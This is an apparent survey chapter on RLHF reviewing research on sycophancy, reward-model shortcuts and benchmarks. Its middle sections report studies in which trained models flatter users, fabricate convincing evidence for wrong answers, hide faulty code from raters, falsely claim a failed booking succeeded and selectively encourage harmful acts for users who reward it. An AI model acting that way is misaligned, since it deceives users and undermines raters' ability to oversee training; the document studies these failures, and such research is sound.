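Treating comparisons as measurements gives designers more freedom to handle disagreement among raters. Designers who want to satisfy average taste have reason to count every rater equally. If they are instead trying to measure harmfulness, they can give more weight to the people a harmful output would affect, who often know more about its effects. They can also treat some raters as mistaken, which makes no sense if the raters' preferences are themselves the goal.

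Even consistent comparisons may not be valid measurements of what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could answer consistently while measuring a different thing, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. If that is why raters disagree, they say, the designers should rewrite the question before trying to reconcile the answers. But a clearer question does not guarantee accurate judgments. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers specifically about factual errors and let them look up the answer, yet the crowdworkers still found the fewest errors in the responses that contained the most.

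## Does training on human approval teach models to flatter and mislead?

Raters' trust in assertive answers is part of a wider worry, that training on human approval teaches models to flatter and deceive. The argument has three steps:

1. Training rewards whatever raters approve of, or whatever a reward model predicts they would approve of.
2. An output can win approval it doesn't deserve, for example by agreeing with the rater or hiding its faults.
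3. Optimisation finds whatever wins approval, including these tricks.

Training on human feedback rewards approval by design, but the claims that it teaches models to flatter and to mislead need evidence. Most of that evidence concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear when the facts or good judgement call for disagreement.

### When optimisation increases agreement

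Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it with probability p. For the policy that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty, the new probability p′ satisfies

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}},$$

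where m_agree is the average of e^{r/β} over the answers that agree with the user, and m_correct is the same average over the answers that don't. Sycophancy rises exactly when m_agree is larger. A policy that almost never agrees with the false belief barely changes unless the gap is huge, because p(1−p) is close to zero.

The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so average scores can be misleading. In an invented example, the starting policy agrees with the user 20% of the time, and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 5, for an average of 0.5. Training with a strong KL penalty (β = 10) lowers the rate of agreement slightly, to 19%, but training with a weak one (β = 1) raises it to 59%. A developer who tested only the strong penalty would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

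Optimisation can amplify a bias toward agreeable answers in the reward but cannot create one, and Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to the raters' choices. If raters reliably preferred answers that correct the user, and the reward model learned this, the same training would make the policy less sycophantic. The argument therefore depends on how often people prefer the agreeable answer.

### Early evidence from raters and reward models

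Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the first broad study of the question, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often dropped a correct answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" When challenged this way, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

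To see whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features. They then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6%, and raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

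They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, and compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who compared only endorsements with explained corrections, also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

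This test was demanding because the researchers had selected each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. But it was easy in one respect, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves and so had no pride at stake.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but during reinforcement learning the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

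### The GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

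User approval also helped the update pass testing. The new model did well in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like the model.

OpenAI's model became more flattering after the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the best real-world example of the argument that training on approval teaches flattery, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its account an early assessment, and didn't report what happens when only the thumbs data is removed. The account also suggests that a well-chosen reward can limit sycophancy, as OpenAI's main reward signal had apparently done before the change.

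### Measurements from 2026

Sycophancy remains common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. When users leaned towards one side of a decision, every model gave more considerations for that side than against it. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Some of those leanings were presumably sensible, so the result shows that models generally favour the user's side but doesn't measure how often this does harm.

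In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They ran three tests on each of three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage. The table gives the sycophancy scores, in per cent, just before and just after training on preferences.

| What the test measures | SmolLM3 (3B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Tülu 3 (8B) |
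|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user on matters of opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. The models had acquired most of their sycophancy earlier, from ordinary text and imitating example answers. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that used verifiable rewards.

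These results count against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out human approval as a cause. Much of the example data came from other language models that had already been through preference training, so the new models may have picked up sycophancy from it. The three models are also small, and they learned from preference pairs by DPO or a related method, which may have a weaker effect than long reinforcement learning against a reward model. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in each model that tracks agreement with the user. In all three families' preference data, the chosen responses activated this pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.

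The preferences depend on who is judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid, then compared three public datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by people using an open website to compare chatbots, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

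| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The crowdworkers preferred agreement most where it was appropriate, while Chatbot Arena users preferred it most when their moral claims were wrong. Even a preference for appropriate agreement could cause problems if a reward model learns from it to favour agreement in general.

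A modest preference can also become a large one under strong optimisation. When two Chatbot Arena responses differed in agreeableness, users picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If a reward model attributed this preference entirely to agreeableness, it would score the agreeable response 0.36 points higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would then multiply the odds of agreeing by about 37. The three open models changed far less. Raters care about other qualities too, and a reward model that has learned those will often give a good correction the higher score.

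### Do models learn to mislead raters?

A sycophantic model exploits what someone already believes. It would be worse if training made wrong answers harder to recognise, because raters could then no longer tell whether training was working. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In APPS, a set of programming problems, another model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated human checkers, who tended to write two or three simple tests in a pilot.

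The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, the students had ten minutes to judge each program, and both earned more for correct verdicts. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 points while barely improving correctness. On QuALITY, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised reward model, and by almost as much with the general one. On APPS, the share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

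After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on ones the models wrote before training, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why they missed the faults. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

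In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the setup produced much of this effect. They read the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY never received the story, so they could judge whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was correct. The policy received only the opening of each story, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to pick the right answer. Without that information, a policy can still learn to be persuasive but can't learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

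They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, disappeared.

A further run by Chandna and colleagues complicates their explanation. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the original policy learned so little, but the newer model or the reasoning step was enough to stop the hacking. Their definition of hacking is also narrow, since a policy could become more convincing when it is wrong even if its accuracy stays flat. Only human judges could show whether this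 happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They retrained in only one of the three settings. For APPS, they found that the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code, but they did not test whether this mattered.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had restricted the information deliberately, because real evaluators also have limited information, and that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the restrictions. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them, but few readers would realise what that implied.

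The human judges in the original study had the full passage, yet they still accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that training against a grader that can't check the facts produces errors that people miss, much as a model can earn reward by hiding error messages when a rater sees only the log. It is poor evidence that RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model both have the information they need.

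### Paid annotators and users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that optimising for users' approval has led real products to mislead people. Their doubts are about training on annotators' approval. The distinction matters because companies have good reasons to train on user feedback, which is free, plentiful and closely tied to what keeps customers coming back.

Users are easier to exploit than annotators in that their messages reveal who they are and what they hope to hear. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who chats with the model before rating it, as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. Information about a user can increase sycophancy without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user before the question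 raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explored what training on user approval could do. They trained Llama 3 8B, a model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The harmful behaviour depended on what each kind of user rewarded:

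- **Therapy-style conversations:** the model encouraged violence, theft or drug use when a user wanted approval for it.
- **Travel bookings:** the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model claimed that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice on risky choices:** the model left out the dangers of, for example, starting to smoke.
- **Political questions:** the model agreed strongly with the user, however extreme the user's views.

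In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. This targeting is hard to detect, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

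The study shows that a fairly simple training method can teach a model harmful ways to win approval, even when they conflict with the model's earlier safety training and work on only a few users. It can't show how common such users are, because all the users were simulated and the researchers chose what they would reward.

### Could a capable model persuade its raters?

Raters' ability to resist a bad argument may matter more as models become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in experiments with 6,923 people. On British political issues, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters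 still trailed by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinions changed, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

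The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results show what models can do when asked, not what training on approval teaches them to do. Also, unlike these participants, raters have the job of looking for faults. But a rater with a few minutes to judge a long, confident answer full of claims faces a similar problem. If the number of claims is what persuades people, limiting the length of answers or giving raters more time per claim should help.

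### How much of the argument holds

Good evidence shows that an output can win approval without deserving it. Reward models sometimes score a polished falsehood higher than a correction, and Chatbot Arena users favour responses that agree with them even when their moral claims are wrong. The effect varies in size and nearly vanishes in the Community Alignment dataset, so collecting feedback differently may reduce it.

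In theory, optimisation should teach models to flatter and mislead whenever the reward favours it. The evidence that this happens in practice is stronger for user feedback, where the GPT-4o update and the simulations both support it, than for feedback from paid annotators. With paid annotators, preference training has sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it, and models were already sycophantic before it began.

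It is still unclear whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead careful raters. To find out, researchers would need to give a current model and its reward model all the relevant information, optimise hard, and have people check the results against known answers. Wen and colleagues had people check the results, and Chandna and colleagues corrected the training setup, but neither study did both.

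## What does a reward model learn, and does it carry over to new cases?

How much a policy learns to flatter depends partly on what its reward model has learned from raters' choices, which don't include the raters' reasons. If raters pick a response that is accurate, long, neatly formatted and agreeable, training can teach the reward model to give higher scores for any of these qualities. The reward model can therefore predict new choices well while basing its scores mostly on the wrong quality.

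### Why good predictions are not enough

Consider a reward model that uses only two features of a response:

$$r = a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores a response as a times its quality plus b times its length, and in every training pair the chosen response is one unit better and one unit longer. The score gap is then a + b, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on that gap. A model that counts only quality (a = 1, b = 0) and one that counts only length (a = 0, b = 1) have the same loss, because both give the chosen response a 73% chance of winning. Held-out pairs from the same source can't distinguish them either, because quality and length go together there too. The models favor different responses only when the better one is not also longer. If it is one unit better but one unit shorter, the first model gives it a 73% chance of winning and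 the second gives it 27%.

Real data contains some pairs like this, so training penalises a reward model that relies on length alone. But if only one pair in ten is an exception, length still predicts raters' choices well, and a large model can lower its loss further by memorising the exceptions. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses the term *shortcuts* for features that correlate with raters' choices in the training data but are not what the designers want to reward. Its examples include length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. Preference data rarely comes with labels for such features, so designers may not know which shortcuts to look for.

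### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts by comparing how reward models handle pairs from their training data with how they handle unseen pairs. They used two public datasets in which people judged replies in their own conversations with chatbots. PRISM contains about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, with replies by 21 models. The 137,000 English-language pairs they took from Community Alignment come from about 770 people, and a single model wrote all the replies.

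For each dataset, they drew 25 training subsets and trained a reward model on each. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets. They kept each person's pairs together, so a reward model couldn't learn someone's tastes from some pairs and then apply them to the "unseen" ones. The *counterfactual memorisation* of a pair is the average probability that the 20 reward models trained on it gave to the person's actual choice, minus the average from the five trained without it. If these averages are 95% and 40%, the pair scores 0.55, and the reward models got it right mainly by memorising it. If they are 95% and 93%, the pair scores 0.02. High scores were rare.

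The researchers then had language models describe each response by 84 features, such as its complexity, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They checked which features predicted the memorisation scores and found three patterns.

Much of the reward models' memorization was of easy pairs. PRISM's users scored each reply from 1 to 100, and the larger the gap between a user's two scores, the better the reward models did on that pair after training on it. On unseen pairs, the gap made little difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues say an ideal reward model would do the opposite, using general rules for obvious cases and memorization for close or controversial ones. They suggest that widening the gap between the model's own scores on a clear case is a safe way to lower the loss. The training objective for PRISM took users' scores into account, which may have encouraged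 the memorization of easy pairs, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective did not use such scores.

The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets' creators had assembled them. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which model had written each reply. The reward models weren't given these models' names but apparently could distinguish them by style. They gave higher scores to replies from models that users generally liked, and did badly on unseen pairs in which a user had preferred the reply from a less popular model. Community Alignment doesn't contain this pattern, but the reward models did much worse there on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people had similar English proficiency to the others and discussed similar topics, but nearly all of them came from a second round of recruitment.

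The reward models relied too heavily on length and compliance when judging unseen pairs. They did well when the user had chosen the longer reply or the one that complied with the request, but had to memorise cases in which the user chose a short reply or a refusal. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the chosen reply was often very short, sometimes a single word. Features related to sycophancy mattered little overall.

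The reward models in this study had only 1 billion parameters. Training made three passes over the data, although the models did best on held-out pairs after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. A reduced version of the experiment, using 3 billion parameters, gave closely matching results, with slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. Their analysis finds only associations, so it can't prove that the reward models respond to length itself rather than to something that accompanies it.

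### Style against substance

A more direct test varies style and correctness separately. In the benchmark RM-Bench, one response in each pair contains a deliberately inserted error. *RM-OPD* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes a three-by-three grid that pairs each style of correct response with each style of incorrect response. The correct response is more polished than the incorrect one in the easy combinations and less polished in the hard ones. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a reward model does well only if it gives substance more weight than style.

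Ye and colleagues list results for twelve published reward models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All twelve scored at least 80% on the easy combinations. On the hard ones they scored between 34.5% and 53.0%, with nine below the 50% expected from chance. For these models, good formatting and extra detail often outweighed an error in the content.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on preferences changes the weight of such features. The researchers compared an open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same. Before the training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell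 from 1.40 points to 0.81. The training moved the scores towards what its designers wanted, but eloquence still earned a sizeable bonus.

The later version agreed with the human label on 74% of the pairs, up from 57%. Revel and colleagues call the other 26% *alignment resistance*. It includes 8% of pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly, so training made the reward model worse on those.

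Some of this resistance probably comes from errors in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked incorrectly. Raters usually agree with one another only about three-quarters of the time, so 74% may be close to the best possible result. The two AI systems may also share a bias that the raters don't have. But the study also found that rewriting responses in a more positive tone often made the reward model's rankings worse, which label errors can't explain.

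### Values inherited from the pretrained model

A reward model starts as a language model, and training on comparisons changes only some of what it learned from ordinary text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

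Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When one developer used the same preference data for both kinds, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". The original pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any preference training.

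They then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference shrank early in training, but it levelled off about a third of the way through and did not disappear. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and sometimes that wasn't enough. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after that many. Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

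One-word answers are a narrow test, and users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between values such as freedom and love. But the experiment illustrates the general problem that a reward model's answer comes from its pretraining when the comparisons contain little information about a question. The choice of starting model can therefore affect a policy's values even if no rater expressed a view on them.

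### How researchers test reward models

The first widely used test was *RewardBench*, from 2024. Each item is a prompt with one better and one worse response, and the prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. Many of the worse responses have a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. The reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gets 50% on average.

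Scores on RewardBench soon approached the maximum. The highest among the reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) is 95.0%. Some training data also overlapped with the test. The developers of Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, removed 4,957 training pairs from a later version because those pairs matched RewardBench prompts.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most sections, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The Ties section uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green".

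These are four of the results that Malik and colleagues report for models released by 2025, in per cent:

| Section of the test | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | INF-ORM (70B) | Skywork-Reward (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 69.9 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
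| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 96.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 74.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 73.1 |

Focus tests whether a reward model can identify an answer that stays on topic. Reward models score lowest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", which a short program could check reliably.

The older Skywork-Reward scored about 93% on the first RewardBench, 20 points higher than here. Part of that drop comes from the format, because a reward model with an independent 93% chance of scoring the right answer above each wrong one would score it above all three only 80% of the time. The rest of the drop suggests that the new questions are harder or that the old score was inflated.

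Later benchmarks are broader. *RM-OPD* combines eight collections with about 35,000 items in total, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can handle diverse preferences. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that most benchmarks use curated data and mainly measure correctness, so they don't show whether a reward model captures what different users want.

### Does a better score make a better policy?

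How well a reward model carries over to new cases depends on how designers use it. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-n sampling, using each of 113 reward models to pick one of 16 answers to each question in maths, coding and other subjects. A model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked.

The results were different when Malik and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores, which came from a different line of models than the policy, often failed to improve it at all. Training on prompts unlike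 those the reward model had learned from also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using that reward model directly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks outputs. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it pushes each output's probability up or down according to how much its score differs from the average. If all the outputs that a policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, the policy barely changes. The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs y and y′ drawn from the policy:

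$$\mathrm{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the training time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V to the power −1/3, where V is the variance of the reward model's scores for the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good answer or a bad one. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, for a variance of 1, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.8, for a variance of 0.0025. Both rank the answers correctly, but the minimum training time is about seven times longer with the second. The bound applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's score, so training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

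The researchers confirmed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models on its judgements and made a perfectly accurate one with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on the same scale. On the policy's own outputs, the imperfect models ranked only 59–66% of pairs correctly, but their variance was three to six times higher than the perfectly accurate model's. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first few passes through the data, training with an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward.

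After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because policies trained on an imperfect reward model stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse as they began to exploit its errors. In a separate test, training on the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true reward was no higher.

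This helps explain why benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling much better. Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of the outputs, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. They also prove that a reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. A single leaderboard therefore can't show which reward model is best for training a particular policy. Differences in variance may be part of the reason the leading reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments failed with policies from a different model line, although those experiments did not measure variance.

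### Evidence that reward models generalise

Despite their shortcuts, reward models learn a good deal that carries over to new cases. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new raters almost as well as those of the raters who supplied the training data. The best scores on RewardBench 2 are far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though most of its prompts were new. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the HelpSteer3 dataset scored 86.9% on RewardBench and 67.9% on RewardBench 2.

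Malik and colleagues found that combining two collections of training data gave a higher average score than using either one alone, for every starting model they tried. One collection was better for safety and staying on topic, and the other was better for factuality.

Larger reward models also tend to do better. When Liu and colleagues doubled the size of their reward model from 4 to 8 billion parameters, its score on RM-Bench's hard combinations rose from 41.3% to 49.8%. But the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 beats several models with 70 billion or more on RewardBench 2. Greater size also doesn't remove every inherited bias. In the Llama and Gemma language models, the difference over "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size.

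A reward model can also benefit from what its base model learned in pretraining. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were better at judging maths than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, because the Qwen model is strong at maths. If the base model can already recognise a correct proof, the reward model doesn't have to learn this from the comparisons.

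*Generative reward models* are meant to make more use of this knowledge by writing out an evaluation of the responses before giving a verdict, instead of producing a score directly. *RM-OPD* compares several small generative reward models from 2025 and 2026, including RM-R1 and RRM. *UXBench Pro* reports that an earlier benchmark, RMB, found the approach particularly promising.

The measured advantage of models that can reason before judging depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one such model, beat Skywork-Reward-V2 by 12 percentage points on the maths section of RewardBench 2, where working through the problem should help most, but trailed it by 18 points on the focus section. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports scores on the first RewardBench of 92.7% for the best generative model in its comparison and 93.1% for Skywork-Reward, which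 has about a ninth as many parameters. The models in these comparisons also differ in their underlying model and training data, so the results can't show how much the reasoning contributes.

### Training against shortcuts

Designers can also change the training to discourage shortcuts. Ye and colleagues measured features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, using simple counts for some and GPT-4o's ratings for others. They then changed the loss to penalize scores that correlate with these features across a batch of responses. They also required a wider score gap when two responses have similar features, because the rater must then have had some other reason for the choice.

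With standard training, the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. With the new method, all three correlations were close to zero. The new reward model's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model of the same size. Policies trained with the new reward model also won more comparisons against GPT-4 without writing unusually long answers.

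A penalty like this can remove qualities people want. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful information, and the features Ye and colleagues measured included GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues make a copy of each chosen response with plainer formatting, wording or tone but the same main content. They then check how much using the copy changes the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. A large change suggests that the reward model is relying on style for that pair, so they give that pair less weight in training. They don't treat any feature as bad in itself. They repeat the check throughout training because the reward model's shortcuts change as it learns. Calculating the weights only once, before training, gave worse results than standard training.

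The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 4B | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, 4B | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Standard training, 8B | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, 8B | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, 8B | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 |

Reweighting the pairs improved the smaller model's hard score about as much as doubling its parameters did. The gains on RewardBench 2 were smaller, at 2.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the larger one. Ye and colleagues' reward model is less than 50% accurate on the hard combinations even though its scores no longer correlate with length, so removing an overall correlation doesn't guarantee good judgement when style and correctness conflict. Even the best model in the table scores the polished but incorrect response higher in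 almost half of the hard cases.

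## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a reward model?

A reward model's mistakes matter more as training goes on, because training reinforces high-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. If a reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand, someone reading a random sample will seldom notice, but a policy trained against it for long enough may produce almost nothing but responses of that kind.

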